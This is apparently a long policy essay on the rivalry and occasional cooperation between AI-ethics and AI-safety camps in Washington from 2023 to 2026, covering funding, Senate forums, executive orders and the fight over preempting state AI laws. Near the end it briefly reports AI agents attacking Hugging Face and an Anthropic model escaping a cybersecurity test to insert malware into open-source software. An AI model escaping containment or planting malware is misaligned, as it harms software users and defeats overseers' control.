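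CSET's *Funding Policy* says that donors must respect its intellectual independence and that it doesn't lobby. Readers can also judge the essay's argument without knowing who funded CSET. Still, the funding matters for how an ethicist hears a proposal for a truce, because the proposal came from an institute that belonged, financially at least, to the richer camp.

That is less true now. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) doesn't list Open Philanthropy or Coefficient among the donors, though the list covers gifts made in 2025 and the institute may still have been spending earlier grants. The two largest donors are Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, which each gave at least $1 million. Ethicists who want tech money kept out of AI policy will not find Google's charity much better than Moskovitz's.

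### Who pays for the ethicists?

The ethicists depend on older, more general foundations. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in December 2021 with $3.7 million from funders including the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* also lists the Kapor Center and George Soros's Open Society foundation. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) puts the foundation's contribution at nearly $200,000.

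Gebru was uneasy about relying on grants. She wrote in an essay for *The Guardian* that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, which makes it risky to antagonise a possible funder. She hoped DAIR would earn more of its income from consulting.

The AI Now Institute refuses money from companies and says its foundation grants are generally not tied to particular projects. According to the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, its backers in June 2024 included Ford, Mozilla, the Open Society Foundations and two organisations founded by Pierre Omidyar, the creator of eBay. It had earlier taken money from Microsoft Research and DeepMind. So a technology fortune helps support AI Now, as another supports the doomers, although Omidyar's doesn't come from a company that builds frontier models.

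These foundations have also pooled their money. Ten of them promised the $200 million in November 2023, and in October 2025 ten announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Six belong to both groups, so the two sums may overlap.

| Source of money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2025 | $351 million |
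| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion |
| Ten foundations, present harms and public-interest AI | Announced 2023 | Over $200 million |
| Humanity AI | Five years from 2025 | $500 million |

If Humanity AI spends its money evenly, it will give away about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Much of Humanity AI's money will go to people who are not ethicists in this sense. Its first round, described in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, gave $500,000 each to AI Now, DAIR and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, and a fund for journalism each got the same amount. Coefficient's grant to Redwood is 140 times the size of Humanity AI's grant to DAIR.

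The older civil-rights organisations are harder to compare this way. The Leadership Conference and the Lawyers' Committee also work on voting, housing and policing, so their total budgets would greatly overstate what they spend on AI. They also have members, a long record in court and decades-old relationships with congressional staff, which grants don't quickly provide. The doomers' total overstates their political strength because a laboratory can spend tens of millions on computing without gaining influence in Congress.

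The two camps rarely compete for the same grant. Nothing suggests that Moskovitz would have paid for audits of hiring software if nobody had worried about superintelligence, which weakens the claim that extinction warnings take the ethicists' funding. A few foundations do support both camps. Rockefeller has given to CSET and DAIR, and the Hewlett Foundation has given to CSET and to Data & Society, a New York institute that studies technology's effects on people. The ethicists' resentment is more about the access that the doomers' larger fortune can buy.

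### Which offices could each camp enter?

Ethicists talk about race, labour and the environment, which in Washington marks them as part of the left. When the ten foundations made their promise in 2023, they wrote about marginalised communities and holding companies accountable for "racial, social, and economic bias" in an announcement published by the Ford Foundation. They organised the money around five needs that Vice President Kamala Harris had identified that day. The Federal Trade Commission had invited AI Now's leaders to advise it in 2021, and the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* a year later. This access was useful because agencies can act without waiting for Congress, but most of it depended on Democrats holding the White House.

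The doomers could raise China, a subject that interested members of both parties on the security committees. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so limits on exporting them slow down Chinese developers. Many effective altruists support such limits because they fear a race and doubt that China's laboratories are careful. Security hawks, who need not share those worries, support them because the same chips could help the Chinese army.

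Horizon's placements reflect this. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank unlikely to host anyone from DAIR, has also recruited fellows.

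CSET had even better access. Its former staff went to the National Security Council and the White House science office. One of them, Ben Buchanan, helped design President Biden's limits on chip exports.

The alliance with the hawks has drawbacks for the doomers. Every time they tell a senator that America must stay ahead of China, they help the companies that use China as an argument against slowing down. The alliance also confirms the ethicists' impression that the doomers are comfortable with military power.

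The newcomers had more trouble in Washington on other subjects. Many came from the technology business, where libertarian views are common: Gastfriend ran a telehealth company, and Daniel Colson, who founded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had started a cryptocurrency firm. Will Rinehart, a sceptic of AI regulation at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, met about a dozen times with people from this loose group. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, reported that existential risk motivated nearly all of them but only one knew about the First Amendment objections to regulating AI. He opposed their policies and had written about those objections himself, so he was a demanding judge. Still, the ethicists' allies could have supplied that legal knowledge, since they include civil-rights lawyers, who spend their careers defending rules in court.

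Party never reliably predicted who wanted rules. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, argued that AI was splitting people according to whether they trusted government to regulate it. Their best example comes from a British parliamentary report on language models, which cited two groups that seldom agree. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that speculative claims about AI risk could help big companies form a protected cartel. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned that big companies could distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, which would like allies on the left in opposing licences. Still, the two groups do agree on this danger, and Raji makes nearly the same argument. They disagree about present harms, for which the Open Markets Institute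 and Raji want much stronger rules and Andreessen Horowitz does not.

### How did the lines move under Trump?

Ethicists lost most of their access to the executive branch after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and their ordinary vocabulary became a reason for officials not to listen to them. In April he ordered agencies to stop giving priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice hurts one group more than another even if nobody intended it. Disparate impact is the legal idea behind comparing how often hiring software selects men and women. In July he signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accurate AI. In its AI plan, published the same month, his administration told the government's standards agency to remove those subjects, along with misinformation and climate change,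 from its guidance on AI risk.

The doomers also lost ground. In June 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. That October Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for a rush of state laws. He treated safety advocacy as a business tactic, much as some ethicists do.

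The right had been preparing this attack for some time. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people." He named Moskovitz, whom Republicans already had reason to dislike because he had given $20 million to defeat Trump in 2016. Cruz's complaint closely resembles Raji's, although he wanted less regulation and she had criticised the doomers to get stronger rules. Her criticism was also useful to people who wanted hardly any rules. The New American, which a subsidiary of the far-right John Birch Society publishes, quoted her in an article on the network's "tentacles".

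In April 2026 the Washington Examiner produced documents on how Buchanan joined the White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, went to work for Biden in March 2021 and then hired Buchanan under the 1970 law. The newspaper pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the same time, and that Anthropic later wanted the chip limits kept.

The documents are weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than they may seem. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Anthropic's letter asking for the limits to stay dates from 2025, years after Buchanan began work on them. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner itself conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that this is different from dictating what they think.

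The doomers kept their access to Republican offices despite the attacks. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office had also worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's most left-wing Democrats, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office didn't reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The ethicists had no comparable access to Republican offices for a bill on racial bias.

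By September 2026 the fear of losing control of AI had reached the populists in both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known socialist in Congress, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke at the same Washington event on 15 September. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that both warned of potentially catastrophic dangers and said AI companies had become too powerful. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) interprets this as a sign that AI was disrupting political alliances.

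Neither Sanders nor Bannon is a doomer in the usual sense. Both had attacked the power of the very rich for years before they began warning about extinction, and when Sanders talks about that power he sounds more like AI Now than like Yudkowsky. Both found extinction warnings easy to adopt because the threat isn't to any particular group. Bannon can say that a machine might destroy everyone without conceding anything about race, but he could hardly endorse the foundations' language about marginalised communities. The ethicists' criticism of corporate power can also appeal to both parties, though their criticism of discrimination mostly can't.

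*Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes very different proposals from the two men. Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon thought legislation would be too complicated and slow and wanted Trump to use his executive powers. Two weeks later Trump brought the AI companies to the White House, but the standards he signed with them were voluntary.

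## What did each camp seek in Washington in 2023 and 2024, and what came of it?

Both camps got their first real chance at a federal AI law in the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT was less than a year old, Democrats held the Senate and the White House, and senators of both parties were asking outsiders what to do about AI.

### The licensing framework

On 8 September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, published a short outline for an AI law. They wanted an independent oversight body to license sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its model before release, keep control of its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

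The outline, which Senator Blumenthal's office released, offered doomers government checks on the most capable models. For ethicists, it offered people a right to sue when an AI system violated their civil rights or privacy, notice when AI was making a decision about them, and human review.

The Future of Life Institute, a leading doomer organisation, wanted regulation to address both camps' concerns. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a 2023 letter to congressional leaders, the institute and the youth movement Encode Justice firmly supported a licensing system like the senators'. They wanted independent evaluators to check for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They also asked Congress to "reject the false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes. Mentioning bias in a letter takes little effort, and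 this one doesn't show that the institute did much about it afterwards. But the institute asked for ethicists' protections in its own proposal at a time when many ethicists were accusing doomers of ignoring present harms.

The ethicists were less keen on licensing. Deborah Raji thought it would entrench the biggest companies, and the Open Markets Institute had a similar fear. Mehlman and Perault report that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who liked the general idea of an AI regulator, also distrusted "golden ticket" licences for large developers. Blumenthal may not have reassured them when he opened a hearing a few days after the outline appeared by saying how much his talks with industry leaders had encouraged him, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-154*.

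Yet the AI Now Institute wanted something close to licensing. In May 2024 its directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, called for rules requiring companies to show that their products are safe before releasing them, and licences are the usual way to enforce such rules. The disagreement seems to have been mostly about who would run the system and which firms could afford it.

This criticism is the closest either camp came to obstructing the other in these two years, and it doesn't seem to have obstructed much. Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). He missed that date, but he still listed licensing among the framework's principles at the last hearing in his series, in September 2024, according to the transcript on Tech Policy Press. The entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals,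 lists the framework as proposed and never enacted.

### Schumer's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023 he and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums". Most of what the public knows about them comes from the *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), for which Miller collected the guest lists and interviewed attendees as they left.

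The first forum, on 13 September, drew 22 guests and more than 65 senators. The senators were not allowed to ask questions. About 60% of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, including Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. The ethicists there were Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom CDIA, a consumer data trade association, lists as a guest. When Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, every guest raised a hand.

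Later forums were more balanced. Of the 108 people who attended the first six, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. "Civil society" was a broad category that included trade unions, civil-rights groups and the conservative Heritage Foundation. AI Now had no part in the early planning, according to an article excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website. In the article, Myers West said she was disappointed by Schumer's emphasis on audits, which would leave underfunded outsiders to police some of the richest companies in the world.

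Members of the two camps met at least twice. On 24 October, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute joined a discussion with Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both worked on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Marc Andreessen, who had published his manifesto a week earlier, also attended, and his presence probably made Tegmark and Nelson look like allies. Guests told Miller that the discussion was civil and that the main tension was over how much regulation was reasonable.

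They met again on 6 December, at the forum on "doomsday scenarios". The seventeen guests included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI. Janet Haven, who runs Data & Society, was there for the ethicists. Schumer began by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" (their estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe) and a matching "p(hope)". Bourgon put his p(doom) in the double digits. Russell noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. The guests also argued about whether a superhuman machine was the right disaster to worry about, or whether discrimination and disinformation could grow into a disaster just as large.

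Haven's written submission to a meeting called to discuss the doomers' priorities is the plainest example of the feud in the whole series. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) argued against those priorities, telling the senators that uncontrollable superintelligence belonged to "thought experiments and future-casting" and should not distract them from people whom AI was already hurting.

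But she didn't ask the senators to reject any particular safety rule, and much of her advice would have suited the doomers. She wanted mandatory testing before release, and pointed out that researchers had learned from tests that models might help someone make new poisons. She wanted companies to disclose their training data, partly so that developers could keep recipes for chemical weapons out of it. She also wanted the law to allow for not using a system at all if it failed its tests. MIRI would probably agree with her that this option is an "irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about extinction.

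Ethicists lost speaking time at the forums to people outside the doomer camp. At the fourth forum, on "high-impact" uses of AI, sixteen guests shared two hours. They included Margaret Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan but no prominent doomers. Several people told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity, said she never got another turn to explain how banks' algorithms discriminate against communities of colour.

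Attendance suggests that senators were not focused only on extinction. Only two senators besides the four hosts came to any part of the doomsday forum, compared with five at the national security forum that same day.

### Biden's executive order

While the forums were going on, President Biden acted without Congress by signing an executive order on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were developing a model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. No company was known to have used that much computing at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them, and cloud companies had to report when foreign customers used their services to train such models. According to Senator Reed's office (2024), the order also required the government's standards agency to write guidance on testing whether AI could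 help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Other parts of the order dealt with civil rights. Biden told the Justice Department to coordinate enforcement of existing anti-discrimination law against AI systems, the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on hiring software, and housing officials to give advice on tenant-screening software. Agencies that run public benefits had to look at how automated systems treat applicants. In March 2024 the White House budget office followed up with binding rules for the government's own use of AI.

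The order required companies to report large models but not to get a license before releasing them, and it created no new right to sue.

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who counts himself a member of the safety community, thought the order proved that the two camps could agree. He wrote in a 2024 Transformer article, *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, that both supported the order and that they often unite once there is an actual proposal to consider. He considered their real opponent to be the technology industry, which was spending far more on lobbying than either camp.

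The ethicists' support for the order is easy to confirm. Hashim names Venkatasubramanian and Raji among those who accused doomers of diverting attention from present harms. A few months after the order, Venkatasubramanian criticised the Senate for failing to build on it, and Nelson credited it with advancing the vision of her *Blueprint*. Civil-liberties lawyers had reservations because the order largely exempted military and intelligence agencies. The claim that doomers supported the order relies more on Hashim's word. He was well placed to know, but he names no group that endorsed it.

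So Venkatasubramanian could attack the doomers in public while backing an order that gave them much of what they wanted. It helped that nobody had to give anything up, since Biden could put both the reporting rules and the civil-rights directions in the order and sign it. A senator who wanted both would have needed sixty votes and might have had to drop one to get the other.

### The Senate roadmap and the shadow report

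Schumer's group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024. According to Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), the senators wanted $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. They also supported a privacy law, transparency requirements and protection against discriminatory uses of AI, but left Senate committees to work out what these would involve. Fortune (2024) wrote that the senators had "punted" on regulation.

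*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) quotes mostly furious reactions from the ethicists' side. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee called the roadmap a treadmill. Kak and Myers West thought the forums had been a stalling tactic all along. Wiley was gentler and welcomed a "first small step", although she too thought the senators had put innovation and industry ahead of real harms.

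The ethicists' complaints about the document were about industry, which suggests that doomers had not captured the process, as some critics of their congressional fellows feared they had. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, did see the doomers' influence. He objected to provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", such as new export controls and the possibility of treating some AI information like nuclear secrets. The doomers had evidently got some of their concerns into the document, but like the ethicists, they got only suggestions for committees to consider, and no law.

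On 20 May the ethicists published their alternative, a "shadow report" titled *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). Thirteen organisations contributed, including AI Now, Color Of Change and the Open Markets Institute, and Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker were among those who signed. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that helped write it, counted 53 organisations and advocates behind it. The report lists demands under eleven headings, including racial justice, immigration, labour, competition, poverty and climate change, with 206 links to evidence. The ethicists wanted enforceable law, and they refused to analyse the roadmap in detail because they thought it futile to engage with a document produced that way.

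None of the eleven headings is about losing control of AI, and the names do not include MIRI, the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute. This looks more like two separate campaigns than a fight. In their summary, the groups blame Schumer and industry, calling Musk, Altman, Andreessen and Ton-That some of the "loudest and most self-serving voices" at the forums. Musk had signed the letter asking for a pause and Altman had signed the statement on extinction, but the groups objected to them as businessmen with something to sell.

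Most doomers would have supported the demand for properly tested systems, and Republicans might have taken a joint report more seriously. But it would also have been harder to write, because the Future of Life Institute has no obvious position on immigration enforcement, and a civil-rights group might have struggled to explain to its members why it was endorsing a warning about superintelligence.

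### Did either camp help the other?

In June 2024, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee were preparing the American Privacy Rights Act, a bill to limit what companies may do with personal data. An earlier draft would have banned discriminatory uses of that data and required large companies to check their algorithms for harm. The next draft left out both protections, as The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* reports.

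Within days, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024) asked the committee to put them back or stop the bill. The 56 organisations that signed it ranged from the NAACP and the ACLU to a Catholic social-justice lobby and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network. None of them was devoted to existential risk.

This shows only that doomers did not help with one letter. The civil-rights groups may never have asked MIRI or the Center for AI Safety to sign, and a safety group may have objected on its own. There is no sign that doomers wanted the protections removed. Still, they missed an opportunity, because they regularly say that present harms matter too, and signing would have been an easy way to show it. The committee called off its meeting on the bill at the last minute, and the bill went no further. Another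 signature would probably not have saved it, since House Republican leaders also objected to it.

The doomers had needed help two months earlier. On 16 April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed rules for what they called extreme risks. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, they described their proposal as the first framework in Congress to deal only with such risks. The four senators wanted licences, as Blumenthal and Hawley did, but offered the ethicists much less.

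| | Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) | Romney, Reed, Moran and King (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | General-purpose models like GPT-4; high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Future models above 10²⁶ operations that are general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work |
| What the licence depends on | Risk management, testing, data governance, incident reporting | Safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats |
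| Protection for individuals | Right to sue, notice of AI decisions, human review | Left to other bills |

Developers would have had to notify the government before training such a model, and sellers of large amounts of computing power would have had to vet their customers. Developers might get a licence to offer a riskier model only to approved customers, but could put a low-risk one online for anyone to download. To avoid antagonizing the ethicists, the senators mentioned bias, fraud and privacy at the start of their letter and wrote that their rules would add to proposals about other risks. But the licensing officials would have considered only the four threats, so a model that was safe on all four would have passed even if it discriminated against Black borrowers.

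In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI praised the framework and asked for more. It pointed out that the senators had considered terrorists and hostile governments misusing AI, but not a system that its own well-meaning makers could not control. Even the senators most sympathetic to the doomers had left out the doomers' central fear.

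It is harder to say what the ethicists did, because the senators collected comments by email until 17 May and a group could have supported or opposed the framework without publishing anything. AI Now and its allies published the shadow report three days after the deadline, and none of its headings covers the four threats. They were clearly working on something else, but that doesn't mean they were trying to stop the framework. Ethicists who disliked licensing had a reason to object, and a licence that ignored civil rights would have given them another. The framework's scope also gave them little reason to help. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute had shown how to fix that by making evidence of fairness a condition of the licence.

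The senators turned their framework into a bill in December 2024, just before Romney retired, and it died when that Congress ended.

### What survived into 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending both its reporting rules for large models and its civil-rights directions. The order rested on presidential authority alone, so Trump could revoke it himself, and Congress had passed no broad AI law to replace it. The government's AI Safety Institute continued under a new name and with a different emphasis.

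One narrow item from the Blumenthal and Hawley outline, a ban on sexual deepfakes of real people made without consent, did become law. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish them. Hawley returned to the larger idea that September. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes his bipartisan bill, which would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI for risks to national security, public safety and civil liberties.

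## When have the two camps worked together since 2025?

The doomers and ethicists won their biggest shared victory in Washington by stopping a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which House Republicans added to President Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. The ban covered both AI models and automated decision systems, so it would have blocked the safety rules that doomers wanted states to impose on frontier models and the anti-discrimination rules that ethicists wanted for hiring and lending software.

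### The fights over state AI laws

That month 141 organisations wrote to House leaders against the ban. They included the Southern Poverty Law Center, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, and the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents staff at Google. All three are closer to the ethicists than to the doomers. The signatories warned that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm without being accountable to lawmakers. The Leadership Conference also opposed the ban.

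On the doomers' side, the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) campaigned against the ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the *New York Times* that the ban was too blunt, though he would accept a federal transparency rule eventually replacing the state ones.

Many Republicans joined them. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the ban, and attorneys general from both parties had already done so. Josh Hawley opposed it in the Senate and Steve Bannon attacked it on his show. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said she hadn't known it contained the ban and would have voted no if she had.

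Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, preserved the ban by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed with him to shorten it to five years and add exceptions. She abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strike the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

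The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to strike the ban once he knew he had lost, and other supporters presumably did the same. The two camps also weren't solely responsible for the result, since the governors were defending their own powers and Blackburn wanted to protect country singers. But both camps did fight the ban, and the companies that wanted it lost.

Both camps could oppose the ban without giving anything up or agreeing on why it was bad. AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* quotes Amba Kak, its co-director, on the "much broader and more diverse coalition" that had formed in favour of regulating AI. She thought anxiety about AI was creating solidarity between people who had not felt it before. But she said that "it’s easy for all of us to agree on what we don’t want" and harder to say what they did want.

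The coalition soon had to defend its win. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Attorneys general and some Republicans in Congress objected again, and the leaders left preemption out. On 11 December Trump signed his executive order. Besides setting up the task force to sue states, he told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so he still needed the courts or Congress to do it.

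The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming it might force AI models to give false answers. The doomers had as much to lose, since California had just passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans. But Trump also said the federal law he wanted should leave the states' child-safety rules alone. This gave parents' groups, some of the most sympathetic opponents of preemption, a reason to drop out.

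Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, now campaigns for laws to protect children online. She rejected that sort of bargain in an interview with Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, saying parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in return for "a bad AI law".

### How did Coxon's resignation change the debate in Congress?

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, his accusation drew 142 million views on X alone within about a day and a half.

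By the next afternoon members of Congress from both parties had responded. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu of California renewed his call for a kill switch. Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, hoped the warnings would persuade his colleagues to regulate AI broadly and quickly. Even Cruz, who had fought for the ban on state laws a year earlier, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails.

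Coxon persuaded fewer people than this suggests. Lieu was repeating an existing proposal, and Bernie Sanders had already called for a ban on superintelligence and a halt to new data centres. Axios noted that OpenAI's agents had already alarmed Washington by attacking Hugging Face. Cruz's change of tone may have little effect on legislation, since "guardrails" could mean a binding law or the voluntary standards that Trump and the companies signed at the end of the month.

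But mainstream Democrats could now ask for more than before. In 2023 Richard Blumenthal had told experts who wanted a pause in AI development that he didn't think it would happen. Two days after Coxon quit, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, endorsed one. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reports that he wanted to make sure that "the pace of development isn't outpacing the pace of risk." *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI on 16 September. Warren has spent her career on banks and consumer protection and is not known as a doomer.

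The warnings also revived the ethicists' complaint about distraction. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), of the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, asked why anyone would panic when the government could use existing laws. They suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were using safety as an excuse and wanted a slowdown because the companies were running through their investors' money.

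The suspicion about motive doesn't fit Coxon, who no longer worked for either company. The point about existing law is better, because prosecutors can charge someone with breaking into a computer without a theory of superintelligence. But they usually act after the damage is done, and a person who believes that a future AI system could kill everyone will want a law that applies earlier.

A week later, in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) made a more careful objection. They argued that the catastrophe warnings treat risk as a property of the model, so the discussion moves to technical safeguards and tends to leave out people's rights, who is accountable, and what an injured person can claim. The letters that reached the Senate that month give this argument some support.

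### The two letters of September 2026

Groups from the left and right began writing to Washington together before most people had heard of Coxon. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security. Two more letters went to the Senate's leaders the following week, two days apart.

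Nine organisations sent the first, on 14 September. Common Cause and others (2026) objected to one section of a bill on digital assets. The section would let banks and other financial firms run "AI test projects" without following some of the laws that normally apply to them. The organisations feared that a firm with a waiver could wrongly refuse mortgages to Black applicants and that regulators would do nothing. A firm might also get permission to stop collecting the data on race that regulators use to detect discrimination. Regulators would have to report to Congress on the projects, but the bill would forbid them to name the firms.

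Twenty organisations and five individuals sent the second letter on 16 September. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal law that let states go further.

| | 14 September | 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Waivers of lending, housing and consumer law for AI tests | Binding safety rules for advanced AI |
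| On both letters | Common Cause | Common Cause |
| Other organisations | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; National Action Network; UnidosUS; The Legal Defense Fund; National Fair Housing Alliance; National Consumer Law Center; United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry; National Community Reinvestment Coalition | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Future of Life Institute; FAR.AI; Encode AI; Secure AI Project; Americans for Responsible Innovation; The Alliance for Secure AI; Humans in Control; Public Citizen; Consumer Reports; Public Knowledge; Common Sense Media; Design It For Us; The Tech Oversight Project; Issue One; Demand Progress Action; CommonDefense.us; Economic Security Project Action; Institute for Family Studies |
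| Individuals | None | Alex Bores; Malo Bourgon; Daniel Kokotajlo; Girish Sastry; Alexander Turner |

Of the 28 organisations, only Common Cause, which works mostly on voting and clean government, signed both letters. The second letter lacks signatures from the ethicists' best-known groups: the AI Now Institute, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society, EPIC, Color Of Change, the Lawyers' Committee and the Leadership Conference. No doomer organisation signed the first letter.

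A missing signature is weak evidence of hostility. Nobody has published a list of the groups that either set of organisers approached, and a fair-housing group has little reason to have a view on auditing frontier models. The wording probably also deterred some groups. The second letter doesn't mention discrimination, and it says the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and possibly existential risks. AI Now could hardly have signed that while its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was calling extinction claims unsubstantiated. The Future of Life Institute had covered both bias and loss of control in a 2023 proposal, so it knew how to write a letter that civil-rights groups might sign.

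The civil-rights groups were more willing to borrow the doomers' arguments. Common Cause and others devoted part of their letter to AI agents that had escaped from tests. They cited the attack on Hugging Face and a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that an Anthropic model had got out of a routine cybersecurity test and put malware into open-source software. They argued that if the companies can't keep AI inside a test environment, Congress should not suspend the law for AI tests on the public.

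The groups mix up two kinds of test in this argument. A laboratory's sandbox is a sealed-off computer, while the bill's test projects are loans to real people with some of the rules waived. A program that scores mortgage applications is unlikely to escape from a sandbox, and it could discriminate without escaping. The groups' stronger and simpler argument is that nobody would be enforcing fair-lending law. Still, the Leadership Conference was telling senators that frontier models can deceive people and cause harm even under supervision, a claim associated with doomers in 2023.

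### The two assemblies

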